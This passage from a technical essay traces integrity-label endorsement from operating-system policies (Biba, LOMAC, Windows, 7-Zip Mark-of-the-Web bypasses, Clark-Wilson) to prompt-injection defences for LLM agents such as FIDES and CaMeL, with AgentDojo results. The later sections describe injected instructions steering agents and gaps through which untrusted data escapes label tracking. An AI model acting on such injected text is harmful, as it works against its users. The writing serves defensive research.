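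Jaeger and colleagues concluded that "UNIX systems are not designed to meet Biba integrity". They looked at only one policy, and a system designed around integrity from the start might have produced fewer conflicts.

### Where strict integrity survived

FreeBSD, another Unix-like system, still offers strict integrity as an optional module, *mac_biba*. Its manual page describes Biba's rules almost unchanged. The module first appeared in FreeBSD 5.0 and is still in the manual for version 15.0, but that doesn't show that many administrators choose to load it.

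The module provides two ways around the rules. A special label, "equal", exempts a subject or object from them. A process can also have a range of levels and change its own level within that range. A process with a range from low to high could drop to low, read an untrusted file, return to high and write what it had read into a trusted file. Biba's proof of the transfer-path theorem for strict integrity assumes fixed levels, so it does not cover such a process.

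FreeBSD's version of LOMAC, described in *mac_lomac* (2002), handles this more carefully. It also lets a process have a range, but demotion lowers the top of the range along with the current level, so the process cannot climb back after reading something low. The module also has an "equal" label, which the developers suggest for a subject that administrators use to relabel anything on the system, making that subject a trusted upgrader with no restrictions on what it may endorse.

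Terminals were a problem for several of these systems. A terminal carries both what a trusted person types and what an untrusted program prints, so neither a high nor a low integrity level suits it. LOMAC treats terminals as high but lets low processes write to them. Jaeger and colleagues did not resolve a conflict over terminals shared by trusted and untrusted programs, but proposed changing a terminal's type and clearing its contents whenever a trusted program takes it over. FreeBSD's strict module has a setting, off by default, that exempts terminals.

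Strict integrity had more success in products for customers with unusually strong security requirements. One was the XTS-400, a computer built to handle data at several secrecy levels. Its operating system enforced both secrecy rules and an integrity policy based on Biba's. According to FreeBSD's manual, traditional trusted operating systems use the Biba model to protect the trusted code base, the part of the system on which all its security depends.

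This is much easier than protecting a ledger that has to accept customers' orders, because the operating system's own files change rarely and an administrator can make the changes during planned maintenance. Very little information has to move from low to high integrity, so the rule against it blocks little useful work. The customers were also unusual. Jaeger and colleagues note that commercial operating systems extended to meet a US government standard for mandatory controls were aimed mainly at government installations and did not spread widely.

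### Windows keeps the rule against writing up

Microsoft brought integrity levels to far more users with Windows Vista. Microsoft's *Mandatory Integrity Control* defines four levels: low, medium, high and system. A standard user's programs normally run at medium, and programs with administrator rights run at high. By default, a process may not write to an object above its own level.

Microsoft's *What is the Windows Integrity Mechanism?* explains that Windows does not enforce Biba's strict policy and doesn't stop a process from reading data at any integrity level. This is close to Biba's ring policy. The designers knew that attackers use malformed files to take over the programs that open them. They assumed that programs handling untrusted data would either run at a low level or verify the data before using it, but Windows does not require either.

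Microsoft considered the low-water mark and rejected it. Suppose a high process has many high files open and then opens a low one. If Windows demotes the process and closes the high files, the application will probably misbehave. If Windows leaves them open, other low processes may be able to take over the demoted process and use its access to them. Fraser's LOMAC avoided the second problem by comparing levels at each read or write, not just when a process opened a file, although it did not yet cover files that processes change directly in memory. But the application still misbehaves when its write fails, and Microsoft had many existing applications to support.

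Windows keeps a small part of the low-water mark policy. A new process gets the lower of the user's level and the program file's level, so a program from a file labelled low runs at low even if an administrator starts it. Microsoft's *Mandatory Integrity Control in Windows Vista* gives the example of an email attachment labelled low. When the user runs it, it can read the user's files but cannot alter them. This protection doesn't cover documents. If a word processor running at medium opens a malicious document labelled low, the word processor stays at medium, and any attack that succeeds inside it also runs at medium.

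In Windows, a process can set an object's integrity label to any level up to its own if it has permission to change the object's owner. A medium process with that permission can therefore raise a low file to medium. Microsoft's *Windows Integrity Mechanism Design* describes a special privilege for setting a label above the process's own level, and by default no user or group has it.

A medium program can also raise the integrity level of data without changing a label. Windows treats every unlabelled file as medium, and it normally leaves files created by medium or high programs unlabelled. If a medium program reads a low file and saves its contents to a new file in an ordinary folder, the new file counts as medium. Any medium program that can read low data is therefore an endorsement point.

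Microsoft chose the medium default partly for compatibility. Windows has a feature that runs most of an administrator's programs at medium. If the administrator switches it off, all of them run at high. If new files took the level of the program that created them, documents written while the feature was off would be high, and the administrator couldn't open them after switching it back on.

The scheme does the more limited job Microsoft intended. Internet Explorer's Protected Mode ran the browser at low integrity, so an attacker who took it over could write to only a few folders and settings, and could not silently install a program to run at startup. Most other applications run at medium integrity and work with medium-integrity files, so the rules seldom affect them. Integrity levels can therefore stay on permanently without users noticing, but Windows leaves out the rule that was meant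 to stop bad data from corrupting good programs.

### The mark on downloaded files

Windows also uses a separate label for files from the internet, called the Mark of the Web. *Trust Propagation Failure in the Recursive-Execution Path of Nested Archives* (2026) describes it as a small extra stream of data attached to a file. The mark triggers defences such as SmartScreen, which checks a file and can warn the user before it opens. People often download files packed into an archive, which then carries the mark. Unless the unpacking program copies the mark to each extracted file, those files look as if they never came from the internet.

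The popular unpacking program 7-Zip has failed to do this in several ways. Zero Day Initiative's *7-Zip Mark-of-the-Web Bypass Vulnerability* (2025) reported that files extracted from a specially made archive lost the mark. Openwall (2025) quotes 7-Zip's release notes, which attribute the fault to archives inside other archives and list a fix in version 24.09. Stevens (2025), in *Reminder*, wrote that attackers had reportedly exploited this flaw, but he thought it mattered more that 7-Zip did not copy the mark at all unless users turned the feature on.

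A later flaw gave the attacker more control. JuliaLang's *JLSEC-2026-1169* (2026) describes archives containing a mark that could replace the one from 7-Zip, so the file was no longer identified as coming from the internet.

None of these programs was designed or permitted to endorse files. They did so anyway because Windows treats unmarked files as needing no warning, and a program that ignores an archive's mark extracts files without one. LOMAC would have handled the same archive without the unpacking program's help. It would have demoted the program for reading a low archive, and the program could then have written the extracted files only to the low part of the system.

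Not everyone agrees that unpacking programs should always copy the mark. NVD's *CVE-2025-46652* (2025) records a similar complaint about another program, IZArc, and notes that the complaint is disputed. One objection is that more marked files mean more warnings, and people get used to frequent warnings. This is a form of label creep, except that users ignore the label instead of being kept from working.

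The systems made different compromises, and the programs or people able to raise a label were not always the ones the designers had chosen.

| System | Rule kept | Rule dropped | Who may upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOMAC | No write up; a process that reads low data drops to low | No read down; no demotion for trusted programs | Pump, syslogd and sshd; administrators using lup |
| UMIP | No write up, with listed exceptions; demotion after contact with low data | No read down; some demotions for named programs | High-level users who clear a file's mark; in the sample policy, also sshd, yum, vim and cat |
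| SELinux example policy | Detailed permissions for each type | No read down and no write up as general rules | In Jaeger and colleagues' analysis, trusted types that sanitise their input |
| FreeBSD, strict module | No read down; no write up | Both rules for anything labelled "equal" | Subjects labelled "equal"; processes whose range spans the two levels |
| FreeBSD, LOMAC module | No write up; demotion on reading low data | No read down; all rules for anything labelled "equal" | Subjects labelled "equal" |
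| Windows integrity levels | No write up; a program from a low file runs low | No read down; no demotion on reading data | Processes with permission to change an object's owner, up to their own level; in effect, any medium program that saves low data as a new file |
| Windows download mark | Checks and warnings on marked files | No limits on what programs read or write | In effect, any unpacking program that fails to copy the mark |

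## What makes raising a label sound

LOMAC let both sshd and lup raise a label, but only sshd checked anything first. A program's exemption from the rules therefore doesn't show whether the data deserves its new label.

*Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) defines endorsement as treating information as more trustworthy than information that has influenced it. In Biba's notation, assigning a value v the level il(v) is an endorsement if v depends on any input x for which il(v) ≤ il(x) fails. The inputs include anything that influenced the decision to produce v. If an untrusted email determines which of two trusted files a program copies, labelling the copy as trusted is an endorsement, even though every byte came from a trusted file.

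People often confuse endorsement with the work that should come before it. Suppose a customer's order has a quantity field. Validation checks a property of the data, for instance that the quantity is a whole number from 1 to 100, and changes neither the data nor its label. Sanitising changes the data to give it some property, for instance by deleting every character that isn't a digit, but leaves the label as it was. It can produce a value that nobody sent, since "-5" becomes "5". Relabelling raises the label and does nothing else. The endorse operation in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal language for agent programs, works this way, but has no effect if untrusted data led the program to run it. Every endorsement includes a relabelling, but a sound one also needs a reason, which usually comes from validation or sanitising.

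Some languages combine the check and the relabelling in one operation. Askarov and Myers (2011), in *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity*, call this checked endorsement, because the program endorses a value only if it passes a test. In one of their examples, a service holds old data and new data, and must not release the new data before an embargo ends. The requester supplies the time of the request. If the service believes any time it receives, the requester can claim that it is already next week and get the new data early. The service can instead check that the claimed time is not in the future and endorse it only then. It releases the new data if the claimed time is at or after the end of the embargo, so a successful request must satisfy

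embargo ≤ claimed time ≤ now,

which means that the embargo really has ended. The requester can still lie about the time, but no lie that passes the check gets the data early.

### Clark and Wilson's certified procedures

David Clark and David Wilson took their integrity rules from business practice. Their paper, *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), divides data into constrained data items, which the rules protect, and unconstrained data items, such as what a customer types into a form. Only a transformation procedure, a program that somebody has certified for the job, may change a constrained item. An unconstrained item can become constrained only by passing through such a procedure.

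When an order reaches a company that follows these rules, it is an unconstrained item. The system authenticates the clerk and looks for an entry that allows this clerk to run the order-entry procedure on the ledger. The procedure then checks the order. If anything is wrong, it rejects the order and leaves the ledger unchanged. Otherwise it turns the order into a constrained item, makes entries that keep the books in balance, and logs enough for an auditor to reconstruct what happened. The clerk cannot open the ledger in a text editor, because a text editor is not a certified procedure.

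Certification means that a person has examined the procedure and vouches for it. If a procedure T accepts outside input, then for every possible unconstrained item u, it must either reject u or produce a result T(u) that is in V, the set of valid constrained items. Ordinary testing tries only a sample of inputs, and an attacker will look for one that the testers left out.

The guarantee works by induction, much like Biba's transfer-path theorem. If the constrained items are valid at the start and every procedure preserves their validity, they remain valid however many procedures run. Clark and Wilson use integrity verification procedures to establish that the items are valid at the start, by checking that they are consistent with the outside world. For a warehouse, that might mean comparing the stock records with a count of the goods on the shelves.

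None of this would stop a dishonest employee from entering a false order in the correct form, so Clark and Wilson also require separation of duty. In a purchase, one person submits the request, another issues the order, another receives the goods and another authorises payment. A thief would need accomplices to get the company to pay for goods that never arrived. The rule applies to software too, since the person who certifies a procedure may not run it.

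Clark and Wilson argued that a lattice of levels is not enough to express an integrity policy. A level determines which subjects may write to the ledger, but not what counts as a valid entry. Lipner's lattice had this weakness, since it gave a forged order the same label as a real one. Levels also relate only a subject and an object, whereas Clark and Wilson's permissions relate a user, a program and a set of data. Suppose a clerk may run the order-entry procedure on the ledger and the address-correction procedure on the customer file. A clearance that covers both procedures and both files would also let the clerk run the order-entry procedure on the customer file.

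The paper attracted enough interest for a workshop that October, and the results were published in *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (Katzke and Ruthberg, 1989). One participant, William Shockley of Gemini Computers, showed how to build Clark and Wilson's system mostly out of labels. His labels provided some separation of duty, because a programmer's clearance covered only unconstrained items and so did not let the programmer start a transformation procedure. But he conceded that clearances could not provide the finer control Clark wanted, so he added a protected list of permitted combinations of user, procedure and data, which the system checked at login.

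Shockley also pointed out that designers can fit any information flow policy to a lattice if they leave "everything else" to trusted subjects that move information "the wrong way". He was right, but this supports Clark and Wilson more than it answers them. Whether an endorsement is sound depends on what those trusted subjects must do with their input, which the lattice doesn't specify.

Certification also limits how far a label can rise. Irvine and Levin argue in *A Cautionary Note Regarding the Data Integrity Capacity of Certain Secure Systems* that data modified by a component can be no more trustworthy than the component. If component c changes object o into o′, then il(o′) ≤ il(c). A certified program may raise an untrusted order to "certified", but an unexamined program cannot, however sensible its output looks. Irvine and Levin note that access checks can't help, because they control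 whether a program can write but not whether what it writes is correct. They apply the limit to whole systems as well. If users see a carefully protected database only through an ordinary commercial application, they have no more reason to trust what is on the screen than they have to trust the application.

### Assured pipelines

A certified procedure is of little use if data can bypass it. Earl Boebert and R. Y. Kain worked on this problem two years before Clark and Wilson's paper, while designing a secure computer called the Secure Ada Target. One example in their 1985 paper, reprinted by Katzke and Ruthberg, is a program that prints secret documents. A labeller has to put the right classification at the top and bottom of each page before an output program sends the pages to the printer.

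Boebert and Kain call this an assured pipeline. To show that a pipeline is secure, a designer has to prove that data cannot bypass the labeller, that nothing can undo or alter the labeller's work afterwards, and that the labeller does its work correctly. Only the last of these depends on the labeller's own code, while the other two depend on the system around it.

Integrity levels do not provide those two properties. If the labelled pages have the same integrity level as the unlabelled pages, or a lower one, a hostile program can change the classifications before the pages are printed. If the labelled pages have a higher level, information has to move up, so the designer has to exempt programs from the integrity policy at each step of the pipeline. Boebert and Kain thought a policy that needed so many exceptions for such a basic job was impractical.

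Instead of levels, they assigned types to data and domains to programs. A table lists what each domain may do to each type. The table for the printing pipeline is short.

| Domain | Unlabelled pages | Labelled pages |
|---|---|---|
| User programs | read and write | no access |
| Labeller | read | read and write |
| Output program | no access | read |

A second table controls which domains may call which. A user's program may call the labeller, which may call the output program, but the user's program may not call the output program directly.

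Most of the proof then comes from reading the tables. Only the labeller can write labelled pages and the output program can read nothing else, so every printed page must have come through the labeller. A conventional program proof has to show only that the labeller looks up the right classification and finds the top and bottom of each page. Boebert and Kain would check the output program by inspection and testing, because device drivers are hard to describe formally. They observe that earlier proofs generally showed that the labeller would mark a page correctly if called, but not that every page had to go through it before printing.

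The labeller is still a trusted upgrader, though Boebert and Kain avoid the word "trust", but it is trusted with much less than LOMAC's exempt programs were. A program on LOMAC's trusted list could read anything and keep its high integrity level, whereas the labeller can only turn unlabelled pages into labelled ones. SELinux later used an extended form of the same scheme, but Jaeger and colleagues found when they studied its example policy that a table with tens of thousands of entries is much harder to check by eye than one with six.

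### CW-Lite

Certification took the most work in Clark and Wilson's model. Shankar and colleagues argue that requiring formal proofs about programs was too demanding for most widely used systems, so those systems had no verified protection of this kind. They propose CW-Lite, a weaker version that keeps the rules on information flows between programs but drops the proofs.

CW-Lite also reduces the number of inputs that must handle bad data safely. Clark and Wilson required this of every input to a program, but a web server reads its configuration from a trusted file and needs to filter only what comes from the network. CW-Lite therefore applies strict integrity at every interface, meaning each place in the program that opens an input, except those that filter. If information can flow from a subject sᵢ to a program s through an interface I that does not filter its input, the integrity level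 of sᵢ must be at least that of s, written il(sᵢ) ≥ il(s).

The programmer marks those interfaces by putting an annotation, DO_FILTER, around the call that opens the input. Shankar and colleagues changed SELinux so that each process has two sets of permissions. The ordinary set allows input only from trusted sources, and the process switches to a wider set only for the marked call. If the programmer of a web server forgets the annotation, the server cannot accept network connections. A forgotten annotation therefore causes a visible failure, whereas 7-Zip's failure to copy the download mark silently endorsed the files it extracted.

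Applying this to the privileged parts of OpenSSH, the software that includes sshd, revealed many unnecessary flows. For example, the default policy let the privileged parts read from a kind of terminal that 200 untrusted subjects could write to, although only an unprivileged part of OpenSSH read from it. After Shankar and colleagues dealt with the conflicts that required only general knowledge of the system, 15 permissions remained. OpenSSH used only three of them, which covered new connections, the creation of terminals for users, and requests from the unprivileged part that communicates over the network.

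An administrator still has to examine three places, though no longer the whole program. CW-Lite checks that a programmer has declared a filter but doesn't check that the filter works. Shankar and colleagues describe the annotation as a contract in which the programmer promises that the code handles the input properly.

Their treatment of copying shows another gap. They recommend a DO_FILTER mark for cp, the standard copying program, even though cp may not need to filter a file's contents. It doesn't interpret them, so a malicious file probably won't corrupt it. But if cp then writes the contents to a trusted file, another trusted program can read that file through an ordinary interface and may be corrupted by it, even though both programs satisfy CW-Lite.

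### Robust declassification and nonmalleable information flow

Programming-language researchers came to endorsement through work on protecting secrets. They started from noninterference, which forbids any flow from secret to public data or from untrusted to trusted data. This rule is too strict for most real programs, for the same reason that strict integrity is. Even a password checker breaks it, since refusing a wrong guess reveals a little about the password. Programs therefore need both endorsement and declassification, which deliberately makes secret information public.

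Declassification is dangerous if an attacker can influence it. In Askarov and Myers's embargo example, a requester could control when the service released secret data by giving a false request time. Robust declassification prevents this by requiring that if one attack doesn't reveal a secret, no other attack will either. A language enforces this by allowing declassification only when both the data and the decision to release it are trusted.

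The password checker also fails this condition, because the guess comes from an untrusted person and affects what the program reveals. The usual solution is to endorse the guess first. But *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization* (2021) points out that earlier definitions of robust declassification forbade all endorsement, so they offered no guarantee for such a program. According to Cecchetti and colleagues, the languages themselves did not limit how secret the endorsed data could be.

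Cecchetti and colleagues use a sealed-bid auction to show the damage. Suppose Alice sends a bid of 100 to an auctioneer whom both bidders trust. The bid's label prevents anyone from reading it unless Alice and Bob both agree. The auctioneer endorses the bid, so that Alice can't change it later, and broadcasts it still sealed. Bob can't read the bid, but he can have a program add 1 to it and submit the sealed result as his own. The auctioneer endorses Bob's bid, then opens both, and Bob wins with 101. The auction satisfies the rules for robust declassification because both bids count as trusted by the time the auctioneer opens them.

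The auctioneer's mistake was to endorse a number that Bob could not have read. Cecchetti and colleagues forbid this with a rule they call transparent endorsement, which lets a program endorse data only if the people who supplied it could have read it. Anything computed from Alice's bid is as secret as the bid itself, so Bob can't read it and the auctioneer can't endorse it. The auctioneer can still endorse a bid of 101 if Bob picks that number himself.

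The combined policy is called nonmalleable information flow. With two levels of secrecy and two of integrity, it lets a program declassify secret data only if the data is trusted, and endorse untrusted data only if the data is public. Data that is both secret and untrusted must stay that way. Earlier languages allowed a program to endorse such data and then declassify it, which is how Bob's bid got through. The policy also prevents untrusted data from influencing whether the program reaches an endorsement, so an attacker cannot choose when one happens.

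The same rule protects the password checker. If the program labels the guess as secret, faulty or malicious code can pass in the real password as the guess and let in an attacker who doesn't know it. The rule prevents this substitution by requiring that the guesser be able to read the guess.

Transparent endorsement limits what the supplier of a value could have put into it, but doesn't ensure that the value is any good. Bob could bid money he doesn't have, and the auctioneer could still endorse the bid. Li, Mao and Zdancewic argue more broadly in *Information Integrity Policies* that integrity defined purely by information flow is weaker than what people need in practice. Clark and Wilson's certified procedures address what that definition leaves out, but somebody has to write down what a valid item is.

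### A date and a picture

Two small upgraders, one that reads a date and one that converts a document, show how much such a specification can guarantee. In the first case, a supplier emails a company about a delivery, and a program needs to put the delivery date in a trusted calendar. A parser accepts only four digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen and two digits. It checks that the month is from 1 to 12 and that the day exists in that month, then returns three numbers instead of the original text. The calendar therefore receives either a real date or nothing, whatever the supplier writes. For example, the parser rejects "2026-02-30", and it rejects a valid date followed by an instruction to forward the mailbox.

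The second case comes from Qubes OS, an operating system that runs a user's activities in separate virtual machines (simulated computers) with different levels of trust. Invisible Things Lab sums up its approach as "Avoid up-transfers!", because a file from a less trusted machine may take over a buggy program in a more trusted one. This advice amounts to Biba's no-read-down rule, and it has the usual problem that people have to open the invoices and contracts others send them.

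PDF files are hard to make safe because the format is complicated. A program that searches a PDF for dangerous parts has to interpret the file first, and an attacker can take over the program while it does so. Qubes is designed on the assumption that this will happen, so it sends the PDF to a disposable virtual machine, which exists only for that job. A converter there turns each page into a grid of pixels and sends back the grid's width w and height h, followed by the raw colour values. The trusted machine checks that the dimensions are reasonable and that the data is exactly the right length, which is 3wh bytes if each pixel uses one byte each for red, green and blue. It then builds a new PDF from the images.

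If a malicious PDF takes over the converter, the attacker can send back any bytes, but the trusted machine will treat them as colours, so at worst the user sees a page of noise. This depends on the Qubes developers having explicitly told the image program on the trusted side to expect raw colours. The program normally guesses a file's format from its contents, so an attacker could otherwise have sent another PDF in place of the colour values and had the trusted machine interpret it.

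In exchange, the user loses searchable text and working forms, since the new file is only a set of pictures. In the conversion that *How Qubes makes handling PDFs way safer* describes, Qubes gives the new file a name ending in ".trusted.pdf" and moves the original to a folder for untrusted PDFs. The user can still bypass the conversion by opening the original by mistake, so this arrangement lacks one of the properties that Boebert and Kain required of a pipeline.

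| | Date parser | Qubes PDF conversion |
|---|---|---|
| What may come out | A real calendar date | A grid of colours of the stated size |
| What enforces it | A short parser | A length check and a fixed reading of the bytes as colours |
| What it guarantees | No other text from the email reaches the calendar | None of the original PDF's code or structure reaches the new file |
| What it leaves open | The date may be false | The picture may lie |

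Both guarantees assume that the small program doing the check has no serious bug, and neither ensures that the content is true. A supplier can give a false delivery date, and a converted invoice can still show a thief's bank account number. The word "trusted" in the converted file's name means only that the file should be harmless to the computer. The file might still harm an AI agent that can read images, because an instruction on the page is still legible after conversion.

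### Four tests for an endorsement

None of these designs is complete on its own, but taken together they suggest four tests for an endorsement point:

1. The designer has specified the acceptable outputs in advance.
2. Code that the attacker's data cannot steer makes the check.
3. Upgrades happen only at marked places, and each one leaves a record in a log.
4. The property that the code checks is the one that the later action relies on.

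The idea of specifying the outputs comes from Clark and Wilson's requirement that a procedure either produce a valid item or reject its input. A specification helps only if it excludes something an attacker wants. "Any text of up to 500 characters" is a specification, but it allows almost any instruction. The number of allowed outputs is an unreliable guide to safety. For example, Qubes accepts every combination of the 4.2 million bytes in a page of 1,000 by 1,400 pixels, which is safe for an image viewer because it only displays the colours.

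The second test requires that the attacker's data can select only among results the designer allowed, and can't alter the check itself. A supplier can still choose which date the parser returns, and whether it returns one. Not every program that touches the data has to pass this test. Qubes tolerates an attacker taking over the converter completely, because the check happens afterwards on the trusted machine. But if the image program on that machine had been free to guess the format, the attacker's data would have chosen which code read it.

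Assured pipelines and CW-Lite mark the places where a label can be raised, and the Clark-Wilson model supplies the log. Windows lets an upgrade happen with no mark in the program whenever a medium-integrity program reads a low-integrity file and saves its contents as a new file. A log doesn't prevent a bad upgrade, but it lets people trace what a faulty upgrader let through and withdraw it. Separation of duty also matters, because a mark is weak evidence that anybody checked if the person who marks the endorsement point also benefits from it.

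The last test, which is the easiest to overlook, is whether every value with the property that the upgrader checks also has the property that the later action needs. If not, the endorsement is unsound for that action. Askarov and Myers's embargo passes, because any claimed time between the end of the embargo and the present proves that the embargo has ended. Marking cp as a filter fails if a later program relies on the contents of the copy, because we know only that the contents won't harm cp.

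Whether the date parser's check justifies raising the label depends on how the date will be used. A calendar that only displays the date needs a valid date, and the parser checks that it is one. But parsing can't establish that the goods will arrive on that date, which matters to a payment system that releases money on the delivery date. The payment program would have to compare the date with something the supplier doesn't control, such as the warehouse's record of receipt. If the only labels are "trusted" and "untrusted", a date endorsed for the calendar would also satisfy a payment policy that requires only trusted inputs.

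## How agent systems track labels, and the tasks they lose

Costa and colleagues used only those two integrity labels when they tested FIDES, an agent system they built at Microsoft. They compared it with a basic planner, which runs the ordinary agent loop and keeps a single label for the whole conversation.

### One label for the whole conversation

The conversation starts out trusted, and the software around the model joins the label of each tool result to the conversation's own. If the starting label is ℓ₀ and n results arrive with labels ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, the conversation's label is

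ℓ₀ ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ,

which is untrusted as soon as one result is. The model's next tool call takes the same label.

The simplest labelled agent is therefore a low-water-mark process, with the conversation as the subject and each tool result as an object. *Language-Based Agent Control*, by Timothy Zhou, Loris D'Antoni and Nadia Polikarpova, calls its system's rule a low-watermark policy and cites Biba.

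Suppose a user asks the basic planner to send a colleague the three latest emails in a Slack message, and the policy allows consequential actions only from a trusted conversation. Reading the emails makes the conversation untrusted, so the software blocks the message, even if the emails are harmless. This is the self-revocation problem again. If the planner had sent a message first and read the emails afterwards, the policy would have allowed both calls.

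An agent can also lose its label faster than most operating-system processes, because one tool call may return a whole mailbox.

Labels also spread to stored data. When a tool writes something, the software labels the stored item with the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and whatever the tool read. A note that the agent saves after reading a stranger's email is therefore untrusted, and so is any later conversation that opens the note. This is label creep, although a tool that overwrites the note with purely trusted data also replaces its label.

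Agents handle a refusal better than most Unix programs. The software returns the refusal to the planner as the result of the tool call, so the planner can try another approach or finish the rest of the task.

A single label for everything is crude, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes anything finer as an open problem for language models.

### Hiding results in variables

FIDES keeps the conversation trusted by keeping untrusted data out of it. When a tool returns a result, the software compares each part's label with the conversation's label. If a part would lower the conversation's label, the software stores it in a variable, a named slot in memory outside the conversation, and the planner receives only the variable's name. If an email has a trusted date but an untrusted subject and body, the planner receives the date and two variable names.

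The planner can use a variable's name as an argument. To forward the emails, it asks to send the colleague a Slack message with the variable's name as the text, and the software replaces the name with the emails just before the tool runs. The choice of tool and the recipient are labeled trusted, because the planner took them from the user's request, while the text of the message is labeled untrusted.

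A policy that requires every argument to be trusted would still refuse the call. Costa and colleagues suggest requiring trust for the choice of tool and the recipient but not for the message. A stranger's words can then reach the colleague, but they can't determine whether a message goes out or who receives it.

An agent can forward text without reading it, but it has to read the text to summarise it. If the user wants a summary, the planner has a quarantined model summarise the variable. The summary goes into a new variable, which the planner passes to the messaging tool without reading it. A planted instruction might still make the quarantined model return an empty summary, but the model has no tools to misuse. FIDES labels the summary as untrusted, like the emails, though designs differ in how they label such summaries.

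The planner can also open a variable with a tool called inspect. The contents then enter the conversation, which takes on their label. FIDES is therefore still a low-water-mark system, but the conversation's label falls only when the planner inspects a variable.

Simon Willison proposed this division of work in *The Dual LLM Pattern for Building AI Assistants that Can Resist Prompt Injection* (2023). A privileged model plans and calls tools but never sees untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text but can't call tools. The privileged model refers to the text only by variable names. FIDES changes this pattern by hiding only the data that would lower the label, so the planner can still use the rest.

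### Writing the plan before reading the data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that separates planning from reading more strictly. The privileged model writes a program from the user's request alone, in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and sends untrusted text to a quarantined model. The interpreter also labels each value by its source and checks the labels before a sensitive call.

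A planted email can't add a tool call to this program, because the program is complete before the interpreter opens the email. But the program may contain branches, and untrusted data can decide which branch runs. If a program sends a message only when an email mentions a deadline, the email affects whether the program sends the message, even if none of the email's text appears in it.

Labels therefore have to follow decisions as well as data. *SPA* (2026), another design in which the model plans first, does this with a program-counter label, written pc, for the influences on whether a step runs. If a branch tests a value with label λ(p), every step inside the branch gets the label

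pc′ = pc ⊔ λ(p)

joined with the labels of its own inputs. A payment inside a branch that tests an untrusted email is then untrusted, even if the user supplied the amount and the recipient.

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows that CaMeL raises a variable's secrecy label only in the branch that the interpreter takes. The paper's example, which goes back to the 1970s, uses two variables, tmp and rich, that both start out true. If the account balance is above some threshold, the program sets tmp to false. If tmp is still true, it sets rich to false. If rich is still true, it emails the attacker. With a large balance, the program skips the line that changes rich, so rich keeps its public label even though its value now reveals that the balance is above the threshold. Integrity labels that spread this way have the same gap, because an untrusted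 value could determine a variable that still counts as trusted.

*SPA* avoids the problem by checking the whole plan, with the steps inside its branches, before any of it runs.

Garby and colleagues found two other places where CaMeL loses track of influence. Inserting an untrusted value into text makes the value trusted. And when a program fails, the privileged model writes a new one that starts with clean labels, even though the error message that prompted it may depend on untrusted data. CaMeL's designers knew about the retries and made the system censor error messages to limit the damage. Both gaps are unintended endorsement points, much like the unpacking programs that dropped Windows's download mark. Garby and colleagues responded by building agents in LLMbda, the formal language with an explicit endorse operation, and giving a computer-checked proof that its label tracking is correct.

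### What enforcement costs

Most of the evidence on usefulness comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues published in 2024. It simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank account and a Slack workspace. The four settings include 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 36 injection tasks, such as getting the agent to invite an outsider to Slack. The benchmark plants the attacker's instructions in data that the agent's tools return. Utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes, and an attack succeeds if the agent achieves the attacker's goal.

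AgentDojo has no trust labels, so Costa and colleagues added their own. They marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks wrote to it. This rule is convenient for testing, but it can understate how much data is untrusted, because a field that outsiders can write to still counts as trusted if no attack in the benchmark uses it.

They also used fairly permissive policies. For payments, reservations, password changes and deletions, the choice of tool had to be trusted, but the arguments could be untrusted. An agent could send messages and create calendar events even from an untrusted conversation, as long as every recipient was already allowed to read the content and the content had no untrusted links.

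The tests date from 2025 and used GPT-4o, which newer models surpassed long ago. The table shows the percentage of user tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Planner | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no enforcement | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with enforcement | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no enforcement | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
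| FIDES, with enforcement | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Enforcement halved the basic planner's score on workspace tasks and cut it by more on banking and Slack tasks, but successful injections against it fell from 152 to none. FIDES with enforcement also allowed none and recovered a good part of the lost score.

The injection counts come from Costa and colleagues' own inspection of the results. AgentDojo's automatic scoring gives 160 successes before enforcement and 20 after. The researchers had good reason to discount some of these, such as calls that the benchmark counted even though the policy had blocked them. They also discounted attacks that changed only the agent's wording, for example by making it recommend a place as "incredibly gorgeous and worth a visit". FIDES doesn't try to stop such attacks, since they trigger no tool call and leak no secret, but they could still influence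 a user's decision to book a trip.

Travel was the exception, as the basic planner did slightly better with enforcement than without it, though the difference was well within the variation between runs. Many travel tasks use tools that the policy allows in an untrusted conversation as long as no secret data leaks, so the planner lost little by reading untrusted reviews. FIDES did much worse on travel because GPT-4o often mishandled the variables.

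With o1, a stronger reasoning model from OpenAI, FIDES's travel score with enforcement rose from 41.0% to 68.0%. A better model makes fewer mistakes with variables, but the policy still blocks the same calls, so enforcement still lowers scores. In Slack, having to work through variables lowered GPT-4o's score by 29.5 percentage points, and enforcement lowered it by another 16.2. With o1, the variables lowered the score by only 8.6 points, but enforcement lowered it by another 24.7.

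The 2026 tests of CaMeL support the same conclusion. Garby and colleagues ran it three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. With GPT-5.2, it completed 32 of the 48 runs when its policy checks were off and 18 when they were on. With another model, MiMo-v2.5, the count fell from 34 to 18. The margin of error on both scores of 18 is 26.6 percentage points, which is what it would be if six tasks succeeded in all three runs and the other ten always failed. The failures therefore seem to come from the policies forbidding particular tasks, rather than from random variation in the models' performance.

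The checks seem to add little security. With them off, 622 attacked runs finished, and the injection succeeded in only five. Garby and colleagues explain that in 97 of the 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack, the attack needs a tool call or file read that would never appear in a program written for that task. CaMeL's fixed program stops these attacks without labels.

But AgentDojo's attacks are fixed texts, and a determined attacker would adapt. Zhou and colleagues found that their system and CaMeL both resisted all of the benchmark's standard Slack attacks with policies off. In their separate adversarial evaluation, 57.8% to 84.5% of injections failed without policies, depending on the model, and all of them failed with policies. A low success rate on the standard attacks is therefore a poor reason to switch the policies off.

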